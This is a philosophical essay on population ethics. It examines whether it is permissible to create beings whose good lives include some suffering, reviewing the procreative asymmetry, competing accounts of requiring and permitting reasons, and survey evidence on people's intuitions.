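# Creating beings whose good lives include pain, and the procreative asymmetry

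## Good lives that contain pain: the terms and five test cases

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist, and how many. One of its questions is whether it is permissible to create a being whose life will be good overall but will also contain suffering. Most people implicitly answer yes, since they approve of having children and know that any child will at some time be ill, frightened or bereaved. Philosophers have found it hard to reconcile that answer with other common beliefs about creating lives, especially the belief that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable.

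The rule "Do not create minds that suffer" can be read in two ways. It could forbid creating a mind whose life would be bad on the whole (the worth-living rule), or it could forbid creating a mind that will suffer at all, even for one painful day in eighty good years (the no-suffering rule). The no-suffering rule prohibits creating any human child, so someone who meant only to prevent wretched lives could accidentally ban having children. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, takes it for granted that a child's life will inevitably contain many bad things. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describes an ordinary good life as a mixture of joy and sorrow that together make it worthwhile.

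### Lives worth living and miserable lives

A life is worth living if its goods outweigh its evils for the one who lives it, and miserable if the evils outweigh the goods. Earl takes this account from McMahan and adds that the goods and evils must be intrinsic, meaning good or bad in themselves for that individual. The sting of a vaccination is a tiny intrinsic evil. The immunity that follows is valuable because of the healthy years it brings, so those years are counted rather than the immunity itself.

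"Happy" and "miserable" are technical terms for the balance of good and bad over a whole life, not for a mood, so a person with a happy life in this sense may spend a dreadful year in hospital. The definitions don't settle how to weigh the good against the bad. One possible measure relies on the individual's own preferences, so that a good and an evil are equal in size if she would be indifferent between having both and having neither. McMahan thinks this measure is mistaken, since on his account the good elements must outweigh the bad objectively. He gives no label to lives in which the two exactly balance.

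The definition of "worth living" given above requires only that the goods and evils inside a life have sizes, and it needs no comparison with never existing. Defining the term as "better than never existing" causes trouble because, if Amy never exists, there is no Amy for whom her absence could be worse. McMahan concludes that coming to exist with a good life can be good for someone without being better for her than the alternative, and Earl treats the comparison with nonexistence as a metaphor.

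### Total welfare and its parts

The balance of a life is its total welfare, which is made up of happiness and suffering. The philosopher Theron Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, uses both words broadly. Happiness is whatever helps make a life worth living, which may include achievement, friendship and satisfied desire as well as pleasure, and suffering is whatever makes a life less worth living. For simplicity, he measures both in years.

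Suppose a life contains *H* years of happiness and *S* years of suffering, and that a year of suffering weighs *k* times as much as a year of happiness. On the simplest model, the life's total value is *H* − *kS*, and the life is worth living when *H* is greater than *kS*. A life with 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering is then worth living as long as *k* is below 120, so even a reader who gives suffering much more weight than happiness can accept that it is good. This model leaves out how the parts of a real life can interact. For example, a hard apprenticeship may change the worth of the achievement that follows it.

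Two lives can have the same total welfare but contain different amounts of suffering. Pummer compares a life of 60 happy years and no suffering with one of 61 happy years and one year of suffering. If a year of happiness exactly makes up for a year of suffering, both lives have a total of 60, but the no-suffering rule permits only the first.

Philosophers disagree about which of these measures should matter when someone decides whether to create a life. Pummer holds that suffering counts against creating a being even when the being's life is good. This implies an objection to creating any ordinary life, and a defender of ordinary lives has to explain why that objection isn't decisive. Pummer contrasts his position with Teruji Thomas's view that the relevant reasons come from total welfare, so that the bad months in a good life give no separate reason against creating it. On Thomas's view,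 a good life with pain in it needs no special defence.

### Objections, verdicts and two kinds of reason

An act can be right even if someone has a complaint against it. If the only way to save a stranger's life is to shove a bystander to the ground, the bystander has a complaint because it hurts, but the shove is still right. Pummer distinguishes two kinds of complaint that created beings might have. A *pro tanto* complaint is an objection that other considerations may defeat, while an overall complaint is an objection to the life taken as a whole. In his view, someone whose good life includes six months of suffering has a *pro tanto* complaint against her creation but no overall complaint. The fact that she will suffer is therefore not enough to show that it is wrong to create her.

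Objections and other considerations don't add up to a verdict as if each reason had one weight on a pair of scales. A rescue case used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* shows why. A woman who has promised to meet a friend sees a child in a burning building. If going in would only make her break the promise, she must go in. If it would leave her severely burned, she may go in or stay outside. The scales give the right result in the first situation if the child's life weighs 100 units and the promise weighs 25. For staying outside to be permissible in the second, her reason to avoid the burns must weigh at least 100 units. But if it weighs 500, the scales make it wrong for her to save the child, which is absurd because the rescue would be heroic.

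A common repair is to distinguish two kinds of strength that reasons can have. Joshua Gert's *Requiring and justifying* (2003) introduced the distinction, and Pummer applies a moral version of it to the creation of lives. A requiring reason counts towards an act being morally obligatory, while a permitting reason can make an act permissible despite objections without making it obligatory. The danger to the child gives the woman a strong requiring reason to go in, and the burns give her a permitting reason to stay out. The permitting reason makes it permissible for her to refuse, but it does not make the rescue wrong. Muddy shoes would also give her a permitting reason, but one far too weak to make refusing permissible.

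According to Pummer, an act is wrong if and only if the requiring reasons favour some alternative on balance and the permitting reasons for the act over that alternative are not strong enough. An act that fails this test against even one alternative is wrong, however well it does against the others.

Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues that nobody has properly defined the two kinds of strength, because a reason's weight cannot be inferred from an act's overall status. He also argues that the proposals for combining them produce wildly implausible verdicts. The dispute matters here because one defense of creating good lives that contain pain treats happiness as a permitting reason. The rescue case is evidence that weighing reasons on a single scale leaves something out, but it does not prove that distinguishing two kinds of strength is the right solution.

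Two broad views of morality underlie these disputes. On a person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if someone could object to it on behalf of a particular individual. Derek Parfit put the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone". On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it, so adding a good life improves the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates the difference with a line from Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A strict adherent of the total view favours both. The views can also differ in what they assess. Pummer's person-affecting view, for example, concerns which acts are permissible and leaves open which outcomes are better.

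A rule meant to last has to get this right at the start, because it will govern lives its drafters never imagined and later people may be unable to amend it. For as long as the rule stood, wording that was too loose would allow avoidable misery, and wording that was too strict would prevent good lives. The loss of those lives would be grave on the total view, which, as the philosophers Greaves and Ord observe, makes the continuation and expansion of humanity extremely important.

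### The five cases

The following cases adapt examples from Pummer. In each, someone can press a button that creates one or more beings, and the choice neither benefits nor harms anyone who would exist anyway.

1. *Amy.* The button creates Amy, whose life will contain 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering. Her life is worth living. The alternative is to create no one.
2. *Zeke.* The button creates Zeke, whose life will contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness. The alternative is to create no one.
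3. *Amy or Bobby.* There are three options: create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering; create Bobby, a different individual, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering; or create no one.
4. *Albert and Zara.* The button creates two beings together. Albert will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and Zara will have 6 months of suffering and no happiness. Nobody can create Albert without Zara, and the alternative is to create no one.
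5. *The uncertain life.* The button creates one being. There is a 99 per cent chance that its life will contain 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and a 1 per cent chance that its life will contain 6 months of suffering and no happiness. The alternative is to create no one.

The button is deliberately artificial because real decisions to have a child also involve the parents' wishes, the risks of pregnancy and the effects on neighbours and siblings, any of which might settle the matter before the child's own welfare was considered. The cases also do not depend on the beings' species. Earl uses "person" to mean any individual with significant moral status, and Pummer at one point asks readers to imagine a short-lived Amy as a goat.

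Amy represents ordinary good lives, though she is luckier than most people. Her six months of suffering would average about three days a year. Anyone who doubts that 60 good years make up for that suffering can imagine more happiness or less suffering until the life is plainly good, and the question about creating her remains. Zeke serves as a fixed point for testing theories. Hardly anyone thinks it permissible to create him, so allowing it would count heavily against a theory.

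An added option can change what someone may do, so a verdict on creating Amy when the alternative is no one does not automatically carry over to a choice that includes Bobby. In the burning building case, the woman may stand outside if her only other option is to go in and be burned. If she could instead walk on and keep her promise to her friend without being burned, merely standing and watching is wrong. Choosing Bobby, however, would not make Amy's life better, since Amy would not exist. This is the source of the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with creating a worse-off being when a different being would otherwise exist.

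Albert and Zara together have exactly as much happiness and suffering as Amy has alone. On the simple model, someone who looked only at the sum would have no reason to prefer creating the pair to creating Amy, or the reverse. But the suffering is distributed differently. Amy's bad months are part of a life that also includes good years, while Zara gets nothing from Albert's good years. Zara's life is miserable even though it is short and contains less than a hundredth of the suffering in Zeke's.

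Intuitions about Bobby and Albert warrant some caution, because a life with no suffering at all is hard to picture. Pummer, discussing a related case, suggests imagining a being who appears fully grown on an uninhabited planet, never experiences anything painful, never has a wish frustrated and is never even mildly bored. Readers who instead picture a fairly lucky human being are judging a different case, because that life contains some suffering.

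The uncertain life will turn out like either Albert's or Zara's, depending on chance. Its expected suffering, the amount multiplied by its probability, is less than two days, which looks mild by comparison. But a hundred presses of the button would produce, on average, 99 lives like Albert's and one like Zara's, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one miserable life. A person who would press it once, but would never knowingly create Zara in order to create any number of Alberts, has to explain what difference the uncertainty makes, and whether it still makes that difference when many people press the button.

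## The procreative asymmetry and the reasons given for it

Almost everyone would refuse to press the button that creates Zeke, and most people think nobody does wrong by leaving Amy's button alone. The procreative asymmetry is a pair of claims that fits these reactions:

1. The fact that a being's life would be miserable is a strong moral reason not to create it.
2. The fact that a being's life would be worth living is no moral reason to create it.

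Both claims concern the being's own welfare, so someone who accepts the second can still count a couple's strong desire for a child as a reason to have one. Earl takes both claims to be about requiring reasons, so his version allows that creating Amy could be admirable. He denies only that her happiness counts towards an obligation to create her.

### From Narveson to McMahan and Holtug

Jan Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967, in an article on utilitarianism and new generations. His slogan about making people happy comes from a 1973 article. McMahan reviewed Narveson's argument in 1981 and named the asymmetry. He thought it was part of common sense but rejected it himself. In 2009 he still found it compelling and extraordinarily difficult to defend. His 1981 wording allowed that a good life might provide a "relatively weak" reason to create it, whereas most later versions rule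 out even a weak one.

Nils Holtug's (2004) version of the asymmetry is about the value of outcomes. He holds that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, but adding a good life does not make it better. Someone can accept the claims about reasons and reject Holtug's by holding that a world with Amy in it is better, but that nobody has a requiring reason to bring it about. Consequentialists, who explain what people ought to do by what makes outcomes better, tend to start from value. Johann Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) instead derives claims about value from claims about reasons.

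Melinda Roberts has stated the asymmetry in terms of permissibility, saying that it is wrong to create a miserable child but permissible not to create a happy one. Her version is the easiest to accept because a person can believe that a child's happiness is a reason to create the child and still think it permissible not to, just as a person may have a reason to give to charity without being obliged to.

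### Why the two halves need an explanation

Frick points out that the asymmetry is not an instance of the widely held belief that reasons not to harm others are stronger than reasons to benefit them. Our reasons against creating a miserable person seem just as strong as our reasons against making an existing person miserable. But our reasons to create a happy person, if we have any, seem far weaker than our reasons to make an existing person happy. A general difference between harm and benefit cannot explain why creation weakens only the reasons to benefit.

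Earl presents the difficulty as a dilemma about merely possible people. If they don't matter morally, Amy's happiness is no reason to create her, but Zeke's misery is no reason to refrain from creating him either, because he is merely possible until someone presses the button. If they do matter, Zeke's misery counts against creating him, but Amy's happiness should count in favour of creating her. Either way, half of the asymmetry appears to be false.

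### Narveson's explanation: nobody to complain

Narveson's solution depends on whether anyone could complain about the choice. If someone creates Zeke, he can justifiably complain about it, but if nobody creates Amy, there is no one to complain of having missed a happy life. On a person-affecting view, it follows that creating Zeke can be wrong, while failing to create Amy cannot be wrong on account of her welfare.

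Timothy Sprigge objected that if a miserable child has reason to complain about being created, a happy child has reason to be grateful for it. Narveson counts the complaint against creating the miserable child, but he does not explain why the gratitude shouldn't count in favour of creating the happy one.

Derek Parfit worked out a principle that would justify the difference, although he did not accept it. On this principle, it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what is bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. Creating Zeke is bad for him. Creating Amy would be good for her, but if nobody creates her, she is not among the people who ever live, and nobody is worse off.

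This answers Sprigge as far as wrongness is concerned. If I don't give an acquaintance a present, he has no complaint, even though he would have been grateful. Yet most people would say that the pleasure it would have given him was a reason to give it. Amy's gratitude might similarly point to a reason for creating her, one that makes the act admirable but not obligatory. Earl's version of the asymmetry is compatible with such a reason, unlike a version that rules out every kind of moral reason.

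Frick raises a different problem for Parfit's principle. Its verdicts depend on what the agent ends up doing. Suppose someone must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If she creates J, her act is bad for someone who actually lives, while creating K instead would have been bad for nobody who actually lives. So she should have created K. But if she creates K, the same reasoning implies that she should have created J. She therefore can't use the principle to decide beforehand, although J is plainly the better choice.

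A defender of Narveson can avoid this result by comparing the complaints that each option would produce. Creating J would produce a complaint about 25 years of agony and creating K a complaint about 50, so the agent should create J. Declining to create Amy would still produce no complaint. This repair gives sensible results, but it doesn't explain why the comparison should count complaints and not gratitude.

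### Frick's explanation: reasons that depend on existence

Frick tries to explain this by comparing creating people with making promises. If a man knows that he won't be able to walk his neighbour's dog tomorrow, he has a reason not to promise to do it, but knowing that he will be able to doesn't alone give him a reason to promise. He has a reason to keep the promise only if he has made it, because only then does his neighbour have a claim on him. Reasons of self-interest can have the same structure. Lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but owning one is not a reason to climb it.

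Frick claims that our reasons to give someone welfare are likewise conditional on that person's existence. Applied to Amy, his argument has five steps:

1. It matters that people have welfare only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because she has moral status, which depends on her properties, such as having a good of her own and being able to choose her ends.
3. If nobody creates Amy, she has no properties and therefore no moral status.
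4. In that case, the fact that Amy is not happy is of no moral concern.
5. If there were a moral reason to create her for the sake of her happiness, ignoring it would be of moral concern. So there is no such reason.

The argument supports the second half of the asymmetry but seems to undermine the first. Zeke doesn't exist before someone presses the button either, so if reasons about his welfare began only once he existed, nobody would have a reason to refrain from creating him. Frick solves this by making the condition part of what the agent has a reason to do. Let *C* stand for "I create a new person" and *W* for "this person's life is worth living". He rejects "If *C*, then I have a reason to bring about *W*", which gives the agent no reason to act until *C* is true. He proposes instead "I have a reason to make it the case that, if *C*, then *W*", which already applies while the agent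 is deciding.

An agent can satisfy this requirement either by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. Two rules determine what follows when one of those routes is closed:

- If the agent can no longer avoid *C*, she has a reason to bring about *W*.
- If the agent cannot bring about *W*, she has a reason to avoid *C*.

Nothing could make Zeke's life worth living, so the agent has a reason not to create him. The agent satisfies the requirement whether or not she presses the button to create Amy, so the requirement gives her no reason to press it. Once Amy exists, the agent can no longer avoid *C*, and she has a reason to make sure Amy's life is worth living.

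The requirement itself condemns creating a miserable life without recommending the creation of a good one. Frick recognises that simply assuming it would beg the question, so his case for the second half of the asymmetry depends on the five-step argument, especially the claim that welfare matters only because people do. An opponent can accept that claim and still raise Sprigge's point. If someone creates Amy, she will have moral status and her happiness will matter, so why doesn't it count in advance, as Zeke's misery does? Frick can reply that creating Zeke leaves a requirement unmet, while declining to create Amy does not. This is close to Narveson's thought about complaints, but Frick supports it with an account of why anyone's welfare matters. Whether the reply is convincing depends on whether a missed opportunity for happiness can matter when nobody loses by it.

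### The total view and the appeal to reflection

On the total view, creating a life with a certain amount of welfare improves the world exactly as much as adding the same amount to the lives of existing people. Frick traces this to the assumption that the right response to anything valuable is to produce more of it, either for existing beings or by creating new ones to have it. He argues that the assumption is absurd for other values such as justice, since nobody has a reason to create people just so that they can treat one another justly. He also objects that the total view treats people as interchangeable containers for welfare.

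Neither objection is conclusive. Justice concerns how people should treat one another once they exist, whereas happiness is good for the person who has it, so the two values might call for different responses. The objection about containers does not apply to anyone who wants to create Amy for her own sake. Frick discusses a view of this kind, on which coming into existence with a good life benefits the person, and he accepts that it avoids some of the total view's problems. To reject this view, he has to rely on his argument that reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence.

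Rejecting the second half of the asymmetry also raises problems. Earl argues that people would then sometimes violate an obligation by not having children, even when remaining childless would have no bad effects on them or anyone else. They would sometimes have to create a new person rather than relieve the suffering of someone who already exists. A conscientious person would also have to consider the happiness of a possible child each time she decided not to conceive, and Earl finds it obtuse to criticise anyone for not doing so.

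The economist and philosopher John Broome gives the example of road safety. When a government makes roads safer, the welfare of the people it saves is generally small compared with that of all their future descendants, but officials routinely ignore the descendants when they judge whether the work is worthwhile. Frick adds that rejecting the second half of the asymmetry may lead to Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very well off.

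Critics of the asymmetry can soften some of these results by saying that there is a reason to create a happy person, but a weak one that the risks of pregnancy or the effects of overpopulation would usually outweigh. This would also explain why the second half of the asymmetry seems so plausible, since those drawbacks are nearly always present in ordinary life. Someone who says that a couple may remain childless could be responding to the drawbacks rather than to the absence of any reason to create a happy child.

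Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017) that the asymmetry loses its appeal on reflection. Broome, however, argued against the intuition for almost fifteen years and admits that he still feels it strongly. Roberts observed in 2011 that people who see an explanation of the asymmetry fail still do not see why the asymmetry is false.

The outcome affects how much would be lost if the no-suffering rule prevented Amy's life. If the second half of the asymmetry is true, her happiness is no reason to create her. If the total view is true, preventing her life is as great a loss as taking the same amount of welfare from existing people.

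### What people judge

Many defenders of the asymmetry take it for granted because it seems intuitive. The economist Dean Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested whether other people share the intuition. He asked American participants in an online survey to imagine a happy couple who had two children and were unsure whether to have a third. Participants judged whether various facts counted morally for having the child, counted against it or were irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially bad and unhappy one.

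In two versions of the survey, with 232 and 186 participants, about 74 and 75 per cent said that the good life counted in favour of creating the child and the bad life counted against it. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent gave the answers that match the asymmetry. Almost nine in ten participants across both groups therefore counted misery as a reason not to create the child. A prohibition on creating miserable lives requires only that judgement, and not the claim most participants rejected, that a good life is no reason to create someone.

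Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the answers may not show that participants saw a child's happiness in itself as a reason to have her. Participants may have thought that a happy child would bring joy to her parents and siblings. An undecided couple might also worry that their child will be ill or unhappy, and learning that she will be happy removes that worry without necessarily giving them an independent reason to have her. The child's happiness might also offset reasons against having her without being a reason in favour, and participants had no way to say so in the survey. Aaron also notes that when Spears rated the child's life on a ladder from 0 to 10, no more than about 47 per cent of participants counted even the best possible life as a reason to create it.

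In one version, Spears told some participants that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to their answers. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that his figures almost certainly don't give the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible, but he replies that if isolating the intuition takes so much philosophical care, it is doubtful that people have it before they start theorising. This is a good reply to philosophers who rely on the intuition alone, but it is weaker against Frick, who also argues from a claim about why welfare matters.

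Spears's surveys also bear on the appeal to reflection. In one study, he randomly assigned half of the 239 participants to take a test of three short arithmetic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, before the question about the child. He found that these participants' answers depended more strongly on how good the child's life would be. Aaron estimates from the graphs that about 56 per cent of them counted the best possible life as a reason to create the child, compared with 38 per cent of the others. But the participants were spread across eleven levels of life quality and two groups, so only about eleven people on average would have answered each version of the question. The comparison across all the levels is more informative, and it offers modest support for the idea that the asymmetry weakens when people think carefully, although solving arithmetic puzzles is a poor substitute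 for thinking about the ethics of creating people.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about the value of outcomes rather than about reasons. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how much better or worse the world would be if it gained one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. A second experiment, with 369 participants, repeated the questions for an empty world and for a world of ten billion people with neutral lives.

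| Starting world | Average rating after adding a happy person | Average rating after adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, then, respondents rated adding a happy person as an improvement rather than as neutral, and their ratings for the happy and unhappy person were about equally far from the midpoint. This counts against Holtug's version of the asymmetry as a description of common opinion. It doesn't show that respondents thought anyone had a moral reason to create the happy person, because someone can think an outcome better without thinking anyone should bring it about.

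The same researchers found that people give misery extra weight when they judge a population or a life as a whole. They asked 474 people what proportion of a population would have to be happy, or what proportion of the time each person would have to be happy, for the world to be better than no world at all. The happiness was like falling in love and the unhappiness like torture. The average answer to both questions was about 75 per cent, or three units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

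Respondents may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 278 people, describing the happiness and suffering as mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to between 60 and 62 per cent, a ratio of roughly one and a half to one, and the most common answer was 51 per cent. In the earlier simple model, these ratios correspond to values of *k* between about 1.5 and 3, far below the 120 at which Amy's life would stop being worth living.

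Similar respondents gave misery more weight than happiness when judging a whole population, but not when judging the addition of one person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this is because judging a change differs from judging a final state. The rating scale may also have contributed, since it did not measure how many happy people would make up for one miserable person. The difference between happiness and misery reappeared when 789 people chose between civilisations of different sizes. They preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. They preferred the smaller unhappy population at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

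People seem to demand much more happiness when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and none would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an essay from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that people in research by Caviola's group wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The 99 to 1 odds in the uncertain life are close to the point where the average respondent would start to hesitate.

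## Why the asymmetry seems to forbid good lives, and how it can permit them

Almost everyone who accepts the procreative asymmetry also thinks it is permissible to create Amy. The asymmetry doesn't guarantee this, and a short argument seems to turn it against her:

1. The suffering in a life is a requiring reason not to create it.
2. The happiness in a life is no requiring reason to create it.
3. An act is wrong if there is a requiring reason against it and nothing opposes that reason.
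4. Amy's life would contain six months of suffering, and creating her would neither help nor harm anyone else.
5. So it is wrong to create Amy.

The argument works even if Amy's only suffering is an hour of toothache. Extending her happiness from sixty years to six thousand wouldn't change the conclusion, because under premise 2 happiness can't require her creation, and nothing else weighs against the toothache. Pummer calls the general conclusion Same-Life Antinatalism: if the only alternative is to create no one, it is wrong to create anyone whose life will contain any suffering. The philosopher David Benatar reaches much the same conclusion by a separate argument. McMahan points out that parents could then justify having a child only by the good she would do for other people, which would make procreation an "essentially selfish activity".

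Premise 1 goes beyond the asymmetry's claim about misery, because that claim concerns miserable lives and Amy's life is not miserable. The argument also has to assume that reasons attach to the parts of a life, such as a toothache or a bereavement, and not only to its total welfare.

Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, thinks this assumption is hard to avoid. The bad parts of a miserable life surely count against creating it, and it is unclear why the bad parts of a good life should not. If they do, and the good parts of a life are reasons to create it, then we will sometimes be required to create good lives. If the good parts are not reasons to create it, then nothing counterbalances the bad parts, and creating good lives is forbidden. So it seems impossible for a defender of the asymmetry to hold that creating Amy is permitted but not required.

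### Counting only whole lives

One reply is to deny premise 1 and hold that only a life's total welfare generates reasons. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, develops several complete theories of the asymmetry, and Pummer reads him as taking this approach. Frick's requirement that anyone we create should have a life worth living also concerns whole lives.

On the simple model from earlier, Amy's total is positive as long as *k*, the relative weight of suffering, is below 120. In that case, her suffering is no reason not to create her. Zeke's total is negative, so there is still a reason not to create him. The uncertain life has an expected total of 59.4 − 0.005*k*, which is positive as long as *k* is below 11,880. If reasons depend on expected totals, there is also no reason not to press that button once.

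Belshaw objects to any view on which the goods in a life remove our reason to care about the bads. If we could reduce the suffering in a future life and leave the happiness intact, we would surely have a reason to do so. A defender of whole-life totals can agree. Amy would be better off without her six months of suffering, which is a reason to give her the better life if we can.

The approach is less convincing for lives that are barely good. If *k* is 1, a life with 60 years of happiness and 59 years of suffering has a positive total, so there is no more reason against creating it than against creating Amy. Many people would hesitate to create that life because it contains 59 years of suffering. Pummer's own objection is that whole-life totals cannot explain why it is wrong to create Amy when one could create Bobby instead.

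### Belshaw's infants and McMahan's weaker reason

Belshaw accepts that it is impermissible to create ordinary human lives, at least when we consider only the interests of the beings we create. His argument depends on when happiness can make up for pain. If a patient chooses a debilitating operation to live longer, the extra years compensate her for it, because she wants a future and has a reason to put up with pain for its sake. A baby has no such desires, so in Belshaw's view nothing that happens later can compensate it for its pain. He concludes that every human life contains suffering that its happiness does not make up for, since every human life begins with some pain of this kind.

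Belshaw supports this with an imaginary creature that lives for four years, suffers some pain and dies. A second creature grows from its remains and has a long and good life. Belshaw thinks we should not start this pair of lives, because the first creature's pain counts against doing so and the second creature's happiness does not require it. He then imagines a single creature that hibernates after four years and wakes up transformed, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and claims that this makes no moral difference. He reaches the same verdict about human development, although it is more gradual, in effect treating the infant as Zara and the adult as Albert.

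This version of antinatalism does not forbid creating Amy if she appears fully grown. Belshaw thinks it is permissible, though not required, to start the life of someone who is already a person, provided that her happiness compensates her for her pain. But his dilemma was supposed to rule out that combination. If the adult Amy's happiness can compensate for her suffering without requiring anyone to create her, the dilemma alone does not establish antinatalism, and the argument has to rest on the claim about babies.

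McMahan (2024) disputes that claim in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*. Suppose we could act now, without sacrificing anything, so that an infant would have many more good things in its life if it reached 30. The infant cannot want them yet, but McMahan thinks we have a moral reason to act. If he is right, future goods can matter before anyone desires them. Belshaw then has no argument for treating them differently from future evils, which he counts whether or not anyone wants to avoid them.

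McMahan accepts part of Belshaw's point about infants. He thinks that a good at age 30 cannot compensate a baby for its pain, because almost nothing psychological connects the baby to the adult. But a baby's consciousness continues from one hour to the next, which gives it at least a weak interest in its near future. A greater pleasure an hour later can therefore compensate it for a pain now, and McMahan believes that most babies receive such compensation. This seems more plausible than Belshaw's view, which implies that, apart from the interests of others, we ought to kill a baby painlessly to spare it a minor pain, however much pleasure would follow.

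McMahan's own way of avoiding antinatalism is to reject premise 2. He distinguishes comparative benefits and harms, which make someone better or worse off than she would otherwise have been, from noncomparative ones, which someone receives by being created. He then ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest, assuming that the benefits and harms are equal in size:

1. The reason not to inflict a comparative harm.
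2. The reason not to inflict a noncomparative harm.
3. The reason to confer a comparative benefit.
4. The reason to confer a noncomparative benefit.

The first two reasons are almost equally strong, while the fourth is weaker than the third. McMahan does not argue in this reply that the fourth reason exists, but he defends that claim in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013).

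A weak reason of this kind is enough for Amy. If *k* is 3, the top of the range that Caviola and colleagues found, her six months of suffering weigh as much as a year and a half of happiness. Her 60 happy years outweigh that suffering if each year counts for more than a fortieth of its ordinary weight.

Harder lives are a problem for McMahan's view. Suppose *k* is 1 and happiness has half its ordinary weight as a reason to create someone. A person with 60 years of happiness and 40 years of suffering would have a life worth living, but the reasons against creating her would exceed the reasons in favour by 10 units. If such reasons add up across people, the case against creating seven people like her would be 70 units, compared with 60 for Zeke. It would then be worse to create seven people with good lives than to create Zeke, whose life contains nothing but misery. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius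 named this type of implication a "Sadistic Conclusion". McMahan acknowledges that his view may have such an implication, but believes it can be avoided.

He also admits that most people deny we have any reason to create people simply because they would be happy. Belshaw has a useful test for whether someone really accepts such a reason. He thinks having a reason to do something means having a reason to sacrifice something for it, and he suspects few people would make those alive today sacrifice anything to create happy strangers who would not benefit them.

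A defender of the weaker reason can explain why it rarely becomes a duty. Chappell argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that requiring people to procreate would be massively intrusive, since pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney. But pressing Amy's button requires no sacrifice. If her happiness is a requiring reason that outweighs her suffering, someone with no excuse for refusing would be wrong not to press it. McMahan could avoid this by saying that her happiness favours creating her without requiring it. In the infant example he speaks of a reason that need not be a duty. That would bring him close to the view that happiness can permit creating someone without requiring it.

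### Cancelling, and Earl's alternative

McMahan described a view of this type in his 2009 paper. He suggested that the goods in a possible life might count in favour of creating it, which he called a reason-giving function, or only offset the bads in it, which he called a cancelling function. People commonly seem to assume that goods have both functions when we deal with existing people, but only the cancelling function when we decide whether to create someone. This would permit creating Amy without requiring it, but McMahan called the combination "strikingly ad hoc" and did not know how to justify it.

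Earl agrees, and finds the cancelling reply cumbersome as well as ad hoc, because it relies on an asymmetry between harms and benefits, a stricter version of that asymmetry for procreation, and a distinction between two functions of the same benefits. He distinguishes requiring reasons from justifying ones when he defines the procreative asymmetry, but he does not use that distinction to show that creating good lives is permissible.

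Earl looks for a solution in the meaning of "create". In his example, a woman called Anjali learns that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway because she wants to experience finding out that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester, as she had planned. She may have acted badly, but nobody has suffered a miserable life or come close to one. Earl concludes that the reason against creating miserable people is a reason not to *finish* creating them. The other half of his revised asymmetry is that a person's future happiness is no reason to *begin* creating her.

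This would keep the asymmetry from leading to antinatalism, because Amy's suffering would never count without her happiness. If only actual people matter morally, then before Amy's creation begins, neither her happiness nor her suffering gives anyone a reason for or against creating her. Earl accepts that once it has begun, consistency favours a reason to finish creating a happy person, so her happiness can weigh against her suffering.

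The weakness of the proposal is that some acts of creation leave no opportunity to stop. Earl considers a dying scientist who can switch on a machine that will combine a sperm and an egg to produce a baby with a miserable life. The revised asymmetry gives the scientist no reason, for the child's sake, to leave the machine off. Nor does it give a reason, for Zeke's sake, not to press his button. Earl replies that the case is very unrealistic and that the scientist may be open to criticism on other grounds, such as adding unnecessary suffering to the universe. But Amy's button also adds suffering to the universe. If that is a reason against creating Zeke, we are back to the original problem of explaining why it isn't also an unopposed reason against creating Amy.

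### Pummer's three claims

Pummer keeps premises 1 and 2 and argues that something other than a requiring reason can oppose Amy's suffering. His view consists mainly of three claims:

1. There is a requiring reason not to create a life insofar as it contains suffering. The more suffering, the stronger the reason.
2. There is no requiring reason to create a life insofar as it contains happiness.
3. There is a permitting reason to create a life insofar as it contains happiness. Its strength depends on how much more happiness the act brings about than the alternative.

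Pummer derives all three claims by asking what someone could say for or against an act from a particular individual's point of view. Amy's complaint about her six months of suffering supports the first claim. The second holds because, as Narveson argued, nobody can complain of not being created. The third rests on gratitude, which Sprigge appealed to in objecting to Narveson and which Pummer uses to support a permission.

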